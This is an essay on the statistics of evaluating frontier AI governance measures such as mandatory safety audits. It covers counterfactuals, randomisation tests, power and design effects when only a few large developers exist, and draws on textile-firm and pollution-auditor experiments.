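# Evaluating governance interventions when the units are a few large actors

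## Governance interventions, units and the missing counterfactual

Impact evaluation studies whether a policy caused the changes that followed it. Its usual methods suit policies that reach thousands of people, schools or villages, because an evaluator can compare those the policy reached with those it did not. Frontier developers are companies that train AI models at or near the highest current capability. There are few of them, and every law, treaty, export rule or voluntary commitment for frontier AI acts on them or on a small number of states, so evaluators have far less to compare.

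Outside audits are a good working example. Legislators have already had to decide whether to make frontier developers let independent auditors check their safety practices, without knowing whether this would make the developers safer or how anyone could tell. California's legislators added an audit duty to Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), the state's frontier AI law, in July 2025 but removed it before the final text. New York dropped a similar duty from its RAISE Act after fierce opposition, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of nine frontier AI frameworks by the Washington think tank CSIS. Illinois kept the duty in a law its governor signed in July 2026. Starting on 1 January 2028, the largest developers must undergo a yearly audit of whether they follow their own safety framework. The public gets a redacted summary and two state offices get the full report, according to the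 National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance*.

If the audited developers have fewer dangerous failures in 2030 than they had in 2027, the audits might be the reason. Better training methods, nervous corporate customers or the memory of a bad accident might also explain the drop, and the figures for the two years would be the same in each case.

### What it means for audits to work

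An *intervention* is a law, treaty, export rule, audit requirement or voluntary commitment meant to change what developers or states do. A *unit* is an entity that either receives the intervention or does not, here a developer. The *outcome* is whatever the evaluator measures in each unit afterwards, here the number of serious safety incidents in a year. Y(1) is the number of incidents a developer would have if it were audited, and Y(0) is the number it would have in the same year if it were not. Statisticians call these the developer's *potential outcomes*, and the effect of audits on that developer is Y(1) − Y(0).

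A developer is either audited in a given year or not, so an evaluator can see only one of its two numbers. For an audited developer, the unseen number is Y(0). This is its *counterfactual*, the outcome it would have had without the intervention. The table gives both numbers for six invented developers, three of which volunteered for audits. An asterisk marks the number an evaluator would see.

| Developer | Audited? | Incidents with audit, Y(1) | Incidents without audit, Y(0) | Effect |
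|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | 1* | 2 | −1 |
| B | yes | 2* | 4 | −2 |
| C | yes | 3* | 3 | 0 |
| D | no | 4 | 8* | −4 |
| E | no | 6 | 9* | −3 |
| F | no | 5 | 7* | −2 |

The *effect on the treated* is the average of Y(1) − Y(0) over the developers that received the audits. For A, B and C it is (−1 − 2 + 0) / 3 = −1, so the audits prevented an average of one incident a year per audited developer. The evaluator cannot calculate this because she has no Y(0) for any of them. She can only compare the numbers with asterisks. The audited developers average 2 incidents and the others average 8, so audits seem to prevent six incidents per developer.

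Five of those six have nothing to do with audits, because A, B and C were already safer companies. Without audits, they would have averaged 3 incidents, against 8 for D, E and F. The difference is therefore −6 = −1 + (3 − 8), where −1 is the average effect of audits on the companies that volunteered. In this invented example, audits would have helped more at the developers that refused them, where the average effect is −3. A legislator considering compulsory audits would therefore underestimate what a mandate could do, even with a perfect estimate of the effect on the volunteers.

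Assigning the audits by lot would remove the self-selection, but chance could still put the three safest developers in the audited group. Researchers usually gauge the role of chance with the *p-value*, the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if the intervention had no effect. By convention, they call a result statistically significant when its p-value is below 0.05. The p-value is not the probability that audits are useless, and a small p-value does not guard against bias when companies choose whether to be audited.

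*Power* is the probability that a test detects an effect of a given size when that effect exists. Researchers commonly plan for 80%. A study with 20% power will miss a real effect of that size four times out of five, so it will probably find "no significant difference" whether or not audits work. With only a handful of developers, power is low unless the effect is enormous.

The table lists just two potential outcomes for each developer, which is valid only if the incidents at A depend on whether auditors visit A and not on whether they visit B. Statisticians call this the assumption of no interference. A breach of it is a *spillover*, an effect of the intervention on units that did not receive it. Without the assumption, each developer has a separate potential outcome for every way of distributing audits among the six developers, or 2⁶ = 64 in total, and the evaluator sees only one of them.

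There is good reason to doubt the assumption that an intervention on one developer doesn't affect the others. Developers hire each other's staff, read each other's safety papers and compete on release dates, so an audit that delays developer A's model by two months could tempt developer B to rush ahead, or could allow B to slow down. The audit also has to be roughly the same for every developer. Two weeks with full access to a model and an afternoon with some documents are different interventions, even if a statute calls both "audits".

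### How few developers there are

Six is a realistic number of units in an evaluation of a governance intervention. In September 2026, executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary one-page document. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* lists its terms, which include working with an independent external auditor or evaluator.

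Earlier voluntary schemes were larger, though not by much. Sixteen companies took on the commitments that the White House launched in 2023. Another list of sixteen, with many of the same names, accepted the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the Seoul summit in May 2024, and four more companies joined later, by the count in METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). (METR is a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities.)

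The European Union's code of practice, a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, started with some 26 companies in August 2025 (Euronews, *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code*, 2025). By September 2026, the list in the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) had 21 full signatories, plus xAI, which had signed only the chapter on safety and security. Most of these companies, such as the Italian telecoms company Fastweb, are far from the frontier of AI development, and the Commission describes the safety chapter as relevant only to the few providers of the most advanced models. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) puts the number of US firms that produce frontier systems at five to ten.

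Counts under the state laws are less certain. California, New York and Illinois all place their heaviest duties on developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. CSIS applied the California and New York criteria to public estimates of training compute as of May 2026 and found that xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4 and OpenAI's GPT-4.5 were above the compute threshold, which would put the number of developers at two.

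Two is probably too low a count of developers. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) names Anthropic alongside OpenAI among the developers that must register with the state by 1 January 2027, and none of CSIS's three models is Anthropic's. Developers seldom publish their training compute, so outsiders have to guess at it. New York's rule also counts the compute a developer uses for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, according to the National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* (2026), which could put more models above the threshold. Registration may produce a firmer number. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) still treats which companies to cover as a choice California has to make as it puts its law into practice.

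Counting models instead of companies doesn't add independent units, because an audit duty falls on the developer. CSIS found about fifteen more models between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ operations, which would bring the top tier of the EU's rules to roughly eighteen. But if OpenAI has auditors, five OpenAI models are still one audited unit measured five times. Pooling the regimes fails for a similar reason, since Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI all appear among the Seoul companies, on the EU list and under the White House accord.

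### From the rule to the harm

If an audit rule prevents harm, it does so in steps. The rule changes developers' *conduct*. They test more thoroughly, fix the problems auditors find, and perhaps delay a release. Better conduct lowers the *risk*, the probability that a model contributes to some disaster. Over enough years, lower risk means less *harm*. Evaluators can observe some of these links much better than others.

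The rule is public, and conduct is partly visible, more so since SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. Large developers in California must now publish a safety framework and, before releasing a new frontier model, a report with the results of their safety assessments. They must also report any critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, and send it a summary every three months of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally (National Law Review, *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks*, 2026). Singer, Ziosi and colleagues think the purpose of the law is to produce such evidence, because without it governments must choose between acting too early on guesses and acting too late.

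The law's own effect is hard to measure from this evidence. The reporting duty and the records began on the same day, so no comparable incident count exists for 2025. Audits would cause a related problem. Good auditors find incidents that a company would have missed or kept quiet about, so the reported number could rise in the first years while the true number falls.

Audits may also check the wrong conduct. Illinois's auditors will check whether a developer follows its own framework, and these frameworks differ widely. In December 2025, METR found twelve published safety policies, eight of which set conditions for halting a model's development. A developer whose policy has no such condition could pass a compliance audit every year without ever having considered when to halt development.

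Evaluators do not observe risk directly. They infer it from tests of what a model can do and how well its safeguards hold, and from a good deal of judgement about who might misuse it. Harm is observable once it happens, but the harm that these laws mainly target is very rare. The state laws define a catastrophe through thresholds of around 50 deaths and a billion dollars in damage. If each of six developers had a 1% chance of causing one in any given year, independently of the others, the chance of a decade without a catastrophe would be 0.99⁶⁰, or about 55%. If audits halved each developer's annual risk to 0.5%, that chance would rise to 0.995⁶⁰, or about 74%. Ten years without a catastrophe would therefore be the likelier result with or without audits, so an evaluator who waited that long would learn very little about whether the audits had worked.

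Evaluators therefore use *intermediate outcomes*, which are measurable steps between the intervention and the harm, such as a published safety test or the time a developer takes to repair a known fault. These outcomes appear quickly and vary enough to compare, but evaluators still need separate evidence that they track the risk of harm.

### Why the comparison groups are so poor

Having few units is a bigger problem because the units differ from each other. Google and a start-up with one model differ in staff, money, products and exposure to regulators, and any of these could account for a difference in safety. The companies are also rivals, so an intervention on one will spill over to the others.

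The companies also choose their own treatment. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, attended the White House meeting in September 2026, Hindustan Times reported, but neither signed the accord. Both companies are on the EU's list of signatories to its code. Meta announced in 2025 that it would not sign the EU code, but it signed the accord in 2026. A simple ranking of companies from careful to careless can't explain these choices. The reasons presumably include politics, legal exposure and what each company was already doing. An evaluator would have to know them to match each signatory with a non-signatory that makes a fair comparison.

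Binding law removes companies' choice about whether to take part, but it covers all the large developers at once, which leaves no similar company for comparison. Illinois's audit duty, for example, will begin on the same day for every developer above the thresholds. Companies below the thresholds are exempt because they are smaller or further from the frontier, so they make a poor comparison group. Developers abroad are also of limited use, since New York's act, for instance, applies to models that operate in the state wherever the developer has its headquarters. If a developer improves in 2028, it will by then have been subject to California's reporting duties, New York's registration and perhaps the EU code and the White House accord, so the improvement will be hard to attribute to any one of them. According to the accord, "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations",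 which would bring the remaining companies under the same requirements.

Rules can also codify what developers already do. CSIS observes that the more demanding state bills failed while those that mirrored existing industry practice became law. If developers already do most of what a rule requires, compliance will be high but the rule's effect will be close to zero. The Seoul commitments raise the same doubt. Companies began to publish safety policies in September 2023, eight months before the summit at which sixteen companies promised to do so. METR had counted twelve such policies by the end of 2025, but that count alone can't establish the counterfactual of how many would exist without Seoul.

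Evaluators of development aid call this problem "small n". White and Phillips (2012), in a working paper for the International Initiative for Impact Evaluation, define it as having too few units of assignment to test for a statistical difference in outcomes between a treatment group and a proper comparison group. They distinguish n, the sample an evaluator has, from N, the whole population. An evaluator who has visited six villages can often raise the money to visit sixty, but six frontier developers may be the whole population. White and Phillips note that N can even count as one when a policy covers an entire country at once.

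They do mention a way to create a comparison group for some national policies. If everyone is eligible for a health insurance scheme, an evaluator can encourage a random selection of people to enrol and compare them with the rest. This works because the scheme has many individual members. With only six developers, random selection would leave too few in each group for a reliable comparison.

For cases where no such workaround exists, White and Phillips find that several existing approaches share a core method. The evaluator writes down how the intervention is supposed to work, step by step, lists the rival explanations, and gathers evidence that could confirm or rule out each. An evaluator of audits would ask whether the auditors got real access to the models, whether they found faults that the developer's own staff had missed, whether the developer then fixed them, and whether it was about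 to do so anyway. White and Phillips acknowledge that such work is open to bias, because interviewees have their own reasons to credit or blame a programme, and so do evaluators when they choose what to collect and report. With audits, most of the people who know the answers would work for the developer or for the auditor it pays.

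## What random assignment can show with a handful of developers

Suppose a regulator has enough auditors to visit three of the six invented developers, A to F, and picks the three by lottery. The audited group could then be safer from the start only by chance, and statisticians can calculate exactly how likely that is. The regulator would have a good chance of detecting an effect if there were hundreds of companies, but with only six she would have almost nothing to report, even if audits work.

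### Counting the draws

Suppose the regulator draws lots and audits A, B and C. It then records 1, 2 and 3 incidents at those developers and 8, 9 and 7 at D, E and F, a difference in averages of −6. A *randomisation test* compares this result with the results under every other way the lots could have fallen, assuming that audits have no effect on any developer's incidents. Under that assumption, A would have had 1 incident and D would have had 8 whoever was audited, so the six numbers stay fixed and only the labels "audited" and "unaudited" move. There are 6! / (3! × 3!) = 20 ways to choose three developers out of six. The regulator calculates the difference for each, and the p-value is the share of the 20 differences that are at least as extreme as −6.

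The actual draw gives the lowest difference, −6, and the next lowest is −3.3. If the regulator decided beforehand to look only for a fall in incidents (a one-sided test), her p-value is 1/20, or 0.05. If a rise would also have counted (a two-sided test), she has to include the draw of D, E and F, which gives +6. Her p-value is then 2/20, or 0.10.

These are the smallest p-values this experiment can produce. If A, B and C had no incidents and D, E and F had a thousand each, the p-values would still be 0.05 and 0.10, because there would still be 20 possible draws. Under the usual convention that p must be below 0.05, no result could be statistically significant. *The Econometrics of Randomized Experiments* (2016) applies the same test to a programme meant to raise people's earnings, with 185 participants and 240 controls, and gets a p-value of 0.0044. A p-value that small is possible because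 there are vastly more than 20 ways to choose 185 people out of 425.

Two more developers help a good deal. With eight developers and four audits there are 70 possible draws, so the smallest possible p-value is 1/70 one-sided and 2/70 two-sided. This experiment has the same structure as a famous one by the statistician Ronald Fisher, whose account *A Puzzle of Sir Ronald A. Fisher* reprints. A woman said she could taste whether the milk or the tea had gone into a cup first, and Fisher proposed giving her eight cups in random order, four of each kind. Someone guessing would sort all eight correctly once in 70 attempts, and would mix up one cup of each kind in 16 of 70, by the count in the lecture slides *Fisher’s Tea Tasting Lady*. Similarly, if four of the eight developers have a serious incident and all four are unaudited, the one-sided p-value is 1/70, or 0.014. If one of the four is an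 audited developer, the p-value rises to 17/70, or 0.24, and the result is no longer statistically significant.

The regulator could also pair the most similar developers and toss a coin within each pair to decide which one gets an audit. This keeps much of the difference between large and small companies out of the comparison. It also rules out most of the possible draws, because both developers in a pair can no longer get an audit, and three pairs allow only 2³ = 8 draws.

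| Design | Possible draws | Smallest one-sided p | Smallest two-sided p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 developers, 3 audited | 20 | 0.050 | 0.100 |
| 6 developers in 3 pairs | 8 | 0.125 | 0.250 |
| 8 developers, 4 audited | 70 | 0.014 | 0.029 |
| 8 developers in 4 pairs | 16 | 0.063 | 0.125 |
| 12 developers, 6 audited | 924 | 0.001 | 0.002 |
| 12 developers in 6 pairs | 64 | 0.016 | 0.031 |

The t-test, the standard test for a difference between two averages, gives a two-sided p-value of about 0.002 for the six numbers above. The extra confidence comes from assuming that incidents follow a bell curve with the same spread in both groups, and six numbers are too few to confirm that. Alvarez, Ferman and Wüthrich (2025), in *Inference with few treated units*, simulated data in which the treatment had no effect and ran a common variant of the test that estimates each group's spread separately. With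 100 control units and five treated ones, the test gave a significant result 15% of the time instead of the intended 5%. With one treated unit, it did so 84% of the time. They conclude that methods designed for few treated units generally need stronger assumptions or answer a different question.

Hagemann (2018), in *Placebo inference on treatment effects when the number of clusters is small*, proposes a randomisation test that he says performs well with as few as three treated and three untreated clusters, where a cluster is a group of related observations. But the test's guarantee is approximate and applies to large clusters, so each developer, as a cluster, would have to supply plenty of data.

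### What a small p-value would establish

The randomisation test starts by assuming the *sharp null hypothesis*, that Y(1) = Y(0) for every unit. It is called "sharp" because it fills in every missing potential outcome. If audits have no effect on A, then A's unseen outcome equals the one the regulator saw. A weaker hypothesis is only that the effects average to zero. *A Paradox From Randomization-Based Causal Inference* (Ding, 2014) traces this weaker version to the statistician Jerzy Neyman.

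Rejecting the sharp null means concluding that audits changed the outcome for at least one developer, but the average effect could still be zero. For example, suppose that twenty developers would each have between 4 and 6 incidents without an audit, with an average of 5. An audit would cut the number to 0 at ten of them and raise it to 10 at the other ten, perhaps because preparing for auditors takes engineers away from safety work. The average effect is zero. If the regulator audits one developer chosen by lot, that developer will have either 0 or 10 incidents, further from the rest than any other developer. The p-value is therefore 1/20 whichever developer is chosen. A regulator who counts 0.05 as significant would always correctly reject the sharp null, but she would be wrong to announce that audits reduce incidents on average.

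Alvarez and colleagues warn of this problem when a treatment changes the spread of outcomes but not their average. The test works for the average if the effect is the same at every unit, but there is little reason to expect audits to have the same effect at Google and a start-up. Another remedy is to divide the difference by its estimated standard error before comparing the draws. This keeps the test exact for the sharp null and makes it approximately right for the average, but only with many units. *Randomization Inference beyond the Sharp Null* (2021) extends the test to bounded hypotheses, such as "audits reduce incidents nowhere". By rejecting that hypothesis, a regulator could at least conclude that some developer benefits.

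The opposite mistake is to read a failure to reject the sharp null as evidence that the average effect is zero. Ding simulated 1,000 draws for 100 units, 70 of them treated, with outcomes more variable under treatment. Neyman's test rejected a zero average effect in 70 draws, while Fisher's test rejected the sharp null in only 8. A non-zero average effect implies an effect on at least one unit, but Fisher's test can still reject less often because the two tests estimate chance variation differently, and with unequal groups Fisher's estimate can be much larger. Neyman's test doesn't solve the regulator's problem, though, because it relies on a large-sample approximation.

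### How large the effect would have to be

Statisticians often express an effect in standard deviations of the outcome, so the same power calculation works for incidents, test scores or days of delay. The table gives the effect needed for 80% power in a two-sided t-test at the 0.05 level, assuming outcomes are normally distributed with the same spread in both groups.

| Developers on each side | Effect needed, in standard deviations |
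|---|---|
| 3 | 3.1 |
| 5 | 2.0 |
| 10 | 1.3 |
| 26 | 0.8 |
| 64 | 0.5 |

Social scientists usually call an effect of 0.8 standard deviations large. Without audits, yearly incidents at the six invented developers have a standard deviation of 2.9 and an average of only 5.5, so an effect of 3.1 standard deviations would be a cut of about nine incidents a year, more than the average developer has. The 3.1 figure also relies on the assumptions of the t-test. A two-sided randomisation test with three developers in each group has no power at the 0.05 level, however large the effect.

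Because the developers are invented, the table can give both potential outcomes for each one, and we can calculate what the regulator would have found under each of the 20 draws. The true average effect across all six developers is −2.

| Estimated effect | −6 | −4 | −3 | −2 | −1 | 0 | +2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of draws | 1 | 4 | 4 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 1 |

Across the 20 possible draws, the estimates average −2, the true effect, so the lottery removes the bias. But any one draw can be far off. If the lottery picks D, E and F, audits appear to increase incidents. Only the draw of A, B and C reaches a one-sided p-value of 0.05, so the power is 1/20, or 5%, and the only significant result a regulator could get is three times too large.

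This exaggeration is a general feature of weak designs. When power is low, an estimate close to a true effect of ordinary size is not significant, so estimates reach significance only when chance makes them much larger. Gelman and Carlin (2014), in *Beyond Power Calculations*, measure this with an *exaggeration ratio*, the average size of significant estimates divided by the true effect. At 80% power the ratio is only 1.12. Exaggeration becomes a problem when power falls below about 50%, and below about 10% significant estimates also point in the wrong direction fairly often.

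One of Gelman and Carlin's examples is a study that found a 17-point difference in voting preferences between women at different stages of the menstrual cycle. Vote swings in presidential campaigns are small, so they took 2 points as a generous guess at the true difference. If that guess is right, the study had 6% power, and a significant result would have a 24% chance of pointing the wrong way and would on average be 9.7 times too large. They stress that the guess has to come from outside the study. A regulator who judged her experiment using its own estimate of −6 would conclude that it had been quite powerful.

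Lakens (2025), in *Type S and M errors as a “rhetorical tool”*, objects to measures of Type S (wrong sign) and Type M (exaggerated size) errors. He calls calculating Type S errors conceptually incoherent and thinks researchers would learn more from the critical effect size, the smallest estimate that could be significant. For a t-test with three developers in each group, it is about 2.3 standard deviations. In a reply below the post, Gelman defends the measures as a way to understand what happens when researchers select results for significance, though he seldom uses them in his own applied work, where he rarely selects results this way. Neither disputes that estimates selected for significance are too large. If several states ran small audit experiments and publicised only the significant results, legislators elsewhere would expect far too much from audits.

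### More tests of the same developers

Even with few developers, a regulator can collect many test results cheaply. It could run 100 safety tests on the models of each of the six developers and have 600 results to analyse. How much this helps depends on how similar the results from one developer are. The *intraclass correlation*, ρ, is the share of the total variation in results that lies between developers rather than within them. If ρ is 0, knowing who made a model doesn't help the regulator predict its score. If ρ is 1, every test of a developer gives the same result, so a second test adds no information.

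Medical researchers face the same problem when they randomise whole hospitals or villages. *A priori postulated and real power in cluster randomized trials* (Guittet, Giraudeau and Ravaud, 2005) gives the standard correction, the *design effect*, which is 1 + (m − 1)ρ for m observations per cluster. Dividing the number of observations by the design effect gives the number of independent observations that would be equally informative. If ρ is 0.3, the design effect for 100 tests per developer is 1 + 99 × 0.3 = 30.7, so the 600 results from six developers are as informative as 600 / 30.7, or about 20, independent results. With 1,000 tests per developer, the 6,000 results are still equivalent to only about 20. As m grows, this number approaches but never exceeds 6/ρ, which is 20 here.

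The 0.3 is only an assumption, and a lower correlation would make testing more worthwhile. *Sample size calculations for cluster randomised controlled trials* (Hemming, Girling and colleagues, 2011) describes values up to 0.1 as common in medicine, but even those can leave a trial unable to detect the effect it was designed to find. The paper discusses a planned trial of lay support workers, intended to raise breastfeeding rates from 40% to 50%, with 40 midwifery teams, 20 on each side. Randomising individual mothers would have required 385 a side. Randomising teams requires more than 385 × ρ teams a side, where ρ is the correlation between mothers in the same team. Two teams a side are enough in principle if ρ is 0.005, but even 20 are too few if it is 0.07, however many mothers each team enrols.

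The same check gives discouraging results for developers. Detecting an effect of half a standard deviation takes 64 independent results on each side, so if ρ is 0.3, the regulator would need more than 64 × 0.3, or about 19, developers per side. Guittet and colleagues calculate that with five clusters on each side, 80% power to detect that effect is impossible once ρ exceeds 0.079.

Extra tests give a more exact score for each developer, which helps if the scores were very noisy, but the regulator still has only six scores and 20 possible random assignments. She would have more possible assignments if she could randomise something smaller than a developer, such as teams or users, but that would test a different intervention from an audit of the whole company.

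### When one developer dwarfs the rest

The simple form of the design effect assumes clusters of equal size. Martin, Hemming and Girling (2019) note in *The impact of varying cluster size in cross-sectional stepped-wedge cluster randomised trials* that unequal clusters often make a trial less precise, and that the usual correction assumes researchers balanced the groups by size when they randomised. Researchers can't balance six developers by size if one is far larger than the others, because that developer has to go in one group or the other.

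Suppose audits have no effect, and F is a very large developer with 60 incidents a year while the other five have between 2 and 9. In every draw, the group that includes F will average at least 14 more incidents than the other group. Audits will therefore appear to reduce incidents sharply if F is unaudited and to increase them sharply if F is audited.

The randomisation test is still valid in the sense that its false alarm rate over all 20 possible draws is the intended 5%. A one-sided test for a fall in incidents gives a p-value of 0.05 in exactly one draw, the one that audits A, B and C. But that draw is among the ten that leave F unaudited, so the false alarm rate is 10% in those ten draws and zero in the other ten. The regulator knows whether F was audited before she analyses her data, so she also knows which rate applies.

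Statisticians have long disagreed about whether she should use that knowledge. In *unconditional* inference, she compares the result with all 20 draws. This keeps the promise the regulator made before the lottery and prevents anyone from deciding which imbalance matters after seeing the results. In *conditional* inference, she compares the result only with draws that have the same imbalance, here the ten that leave F unaudited. The error rate is then right for the draw that actually happened, but the smallest possible one-sided p-value rises from 0.05 to 0.10.

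Some conditioning is hard to avoid. If the regulator had tossed a separate coin for each of the six developers, there would have been 64 possible assignments, including one with no audits. If three developers were then audited, an evaluator using Fisher's exact test, the calculation from his tea-tasting experiment, would compare that assignment only with the other 19 in which three are audited. *What is a randomization test?* (2022) classifies this test as conditional, but as unconditional when the number of audits is fixed in advance.

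Alvarez and colleagues lean towards conditional inference when there is reason to think an imbalance distorts the error rate, for example because a treated state is much smaller than the comparison states. They add that serious imbalances are more likely when few units are treated. *Cluster-Robust Inference* (2022), a guide for applied researchers, finds that randomisation tests in regression work very well when there are a reasonable number of clusters and they are alike, but frontier developers are few and differ from one another.

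The argument for conditioning is persuasive when the imbalance is as obvious as the one F creates, but with six developers the regulator can do very little of it. *Randomization Tests that Condition on Non-Categorical Covariate Balance* (2018) extends the method to characteristics measured on a scale, such as a company's revenue. If the regulator counted only draws in which the audited group had exactly the same average revenue as in the real draw, usually only the real draw would qualify, and her p-value would be 1 whatever the audits had done. She could leave F out of the lottery instead, but five developers and two audits would give her only ten possible draws.

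### When nothing has gone wrong

All of these calculations need some variation in the outcome. If the outcome is a catastrophe as the state laws define it, the most likely count after a few years is zero for every developer. Each of the 20 draws then gives a difference of zero, and the p-value is 1.

A record with no catastrophes still sets an upper limit on the risk. If the yearly risk at each developer is p, and years and developers are independent, the chance of no catastrophe in n developer-years is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 0.05 gives the highest risk that the record doesn't rule out at the 95% level, which is roughly 3/n. Statisticians call this the *rule of three*. Six developers observed for five years make 30 developer-years, so the limit is 3/30, or 10% a year for each developer (9.5% without the approximation). Five years without a catastrophe at any of the six would therefore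 be compatible with an unacceptably high risk.

The limit is even looser when comparing audited and unaudited developers, because each group of three provides only 15 developer-years. This puts the limit for each group at about 18% a year. The record would be equally consistent with audits eliminating a large risk or creating one. To bring the limit down to 1% a year, the regulator would need 300 developer-years without a catastrophe, which six developers would take fifty years to accumulate.

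## Experiments inside large actors and on those who oversee them

A regulator with only six developers can still randomize among teams inside a developer, the models it releases, audit start dates, or auditors. Most of these randomizations have far more possible outcomes than the 20 ways to choose three of the six developers to audit, but each needs an extra assumption.

### Lotteries for teams, releases and dates

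| What the lottery decides | Possible draws | Smallest one-sided p |
|---|---|---|
| Which 10 of a developer's 20 teams get auditors | 184,756 | 0.000005 |
| Which 6 of its 12 releases get an outside review | 924 | 0.001 |
| In which 4 of 8 quarters auditors work at the developer | 70 | 0.014 |
| In which of 12 months audits begin at one developer | 12 | 0.083 |
| In which of 12 months audits begin at each of two developers | 144 | 0.007 |
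| The order in which six developers begin | 720 | 0.001 |

Whether the regulator gets anywhere near these p-values still depends on how large the effect is and how noisy the records are.

A lottery among teams assumes that auditing one team doesn't affect the others. This assumption is less plausible for teams in the same company than for rival companies, because the teams share managers and code.

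If the regulator randomises which releases are reviewed, she could count the serious faults that users report in the 90 days after each one. She then has to assume that a review affects only the release under review. But new models usually build on older ones, so a repair that reviewers prompt in March will probably still be there in June. She should also make each random draw as late as possible, because a developer that knows months ahead which releases will escape review can save its riskiest features for those.

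A *crossover* design switches the same unit back and forth between conditions, here quarters with and without auditors. Developer A then serves as its own comparison, so it no longer matters that A is larger or more careful than B. When researchers do this with one patient or one organisation, they call it a *single-case* design, and the result applies to that case alone. (Italy's ban on ChatGPT in 2023 also switched one company's product off and on, but nobody chose the dates by lot.)

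The crossover assumes no *carry-over*, meaning that the effect of an audit ends when the auditors leave. Suppose A has 6 incidents in an ordinary quarter and 4 in an audited one, and half the improvement lasts into the next quarter. If audited and unaudited quarters alternate, the unaudited ones will have 5 incidents, and the comparison will give an effect of −1 instead of the true −2. Carry-over does not invalidate the randomisation test of "no effect at all", because an audit that does nothing has nothing to carry over.

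Researchers often deal with carry-over by leaving a gap between conditions and ignoring the data from it. That won't help if the effect is permanent. For example, engineers who learn a better test from an auditor will keep using it after she leaves. A crossover is therefore better suited to an intervention whose effect stops when the regulator withdraws it, such as having an evaluator sit in on release decisions.

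If an audit's effects last, the regulator can randomise its starting date instead. With twelve possible starting months, one developer isn't enough for a significant result, but two are. In a *stepped-wedge* design, every developer eventually gets audits, and a lottery decides the order. If one developer starts each quarter, the regulator can compare those that have started with those still waiting in the same quarter. Anything that raises or lowers incidents equally across the industry then doesn't affect the comparison.

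This works only if the developers still waiting behave as though no audit were coming. A company that knows its audit date may fix problems beforehand, and one that reads a rival's audit summary may fix the same faults early. Both would make audits look less effective than they are. The effect also has to appear fairly quickly, or the analyst has to model how it grows, because developers that start early have always been exposed the longest.

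Illinois could use a stepped wedge if its legislators staggered the start of its audit duty across developers. Some developers may have to wait for auditors anyway, since *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) lists the need for more audit providers among the most urgent challenges. With six developers and one start per quarter, the last would begin 15 months after the first. Legislators might find that delay hard to defend if a developer had a serious accident while waiting.

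### Seventeen firms and a hundred weeks

An experiment on 17 Indian textile firms shows that a small number of companies can sometimes be enough. For *Does Management Matter?* (2011), Bloom, Eifert and colleagues hired an international consultancy to improve management at the firms' cotton-weaving plants near Mumbai. The firms averaged about 270 employees. The treatment group was 14 plants in 11 firms, and the control group was 6 plants in the other 6. Every plant got a month of diagnosis. The treatment plants then got four months of help with 38 standard practices, such as recording defects by type and reviewing them daily.

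The treatment plants went from using 25.6% of these practices to 63.4%, and their quality defects fell by 32% relative to the control plants. Bloom and colleagues recalculated this estimate for all 12,376 ways of choosing 11 treatment firms out of 17, which gave a p-value of 0.017. Yarn stocks fell by 16%, but the fall was not significant on the same test. They first estimated the productivity gain at 11%, then at 17% in the first year in the version they published in 2013.

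The researchers had about 100 weeks of data for each plant. The design effect limits how much repeated measurements can add, but these records began before the consultants arrived. The researchers could therefore compare each plant with its own past, which removed the lasting differences between plants. The firms were also alike in size, product and region, the data came directly from machine logs, and the effect was large. A regulator could obtain long records from frontier developers but couldn't make the developers alike.

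Bloom and colleagues also ran a test that relies on the length of the records. They estimated the effect separately for each of the 11 treatment firms and checked whether the average estimate differed from zero. Such tests need records that behave fairly regularly over time. Alvarez and colleagues note that methods which use a treated unit's own past to judge uncertainty typically require many untreated periods and a stable pattern of random variation. That stability is plausible for looms that weave the same kinds of cloth for two years, but much less so for a developer that replaces its main model every few months.

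The month of diagnosis is worth copying because it gave treatment and control plants the same way of measuring defects. The consultants could often fill in earlier months from the firms' own records. A state that set up identical incident logs at all six developers a year before the first audit would have the baseline that California lacked when its reporting duty began.

Two features of the experiment would cause problems in an AI scheme. The consultants who gave the advice also collected the performance data, so the researchers visited the firms about every two months to check it. AI auditors who both recommended repairs and counted incidents would have the same conflict of interest. Bloom and colleagues also had to approach 66 firms to recruit 17. They found no significant differences between the firms that took part and those that didn't, but a regulator who approached six developers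 and recruited two would have too few to run an experiment.

### Randomising who audits and who pays

Auditors' incentives are easier to randomise than developers' safety practices. In the Indian state of Gujarat, many polluting plants must submit a yearly audit by a private firm. The plant traditionally chose and paid the auditor, much as a company chooses and pays its financial auditor. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the state's pollution regulator to test another arrangement at 233 plants chosen at random from 473.

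At those plants, a lottery assigned the auditor, and a central fund paid the auditor a flat fee. Engineers from independent colleges visited unannounced to repeat a random 20% of the auditor's measurements. In the second year, auditors whose readings were closer to these *backchecks* earned more. The other 240 plants kept the old system.

Under the old system, auditors falsely reported 29% of readings as within the legal limit. They reported that 7% of the control plants exceeded the limit for soot and other particles, but the backchecks put the figure at 59%. The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80%.

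Pollution at the treatment plants also fell, by 0.21 standard deviations. Most of the fall came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed. The estimate is somewhat fragile because capping the highest readings reduces it to between 0.11 and 0.14, though the researchers give good reasons to think those readings were genuine.

This experiment had hundreds of plants but only 42 audit firms in the first year and 34 in the second. Nine of the firms, and later fifteen, worked under both systems at once. The same firm reported higher pollution at plants under the new system than under the old one, so better auditors joining the new system can't explain the result.

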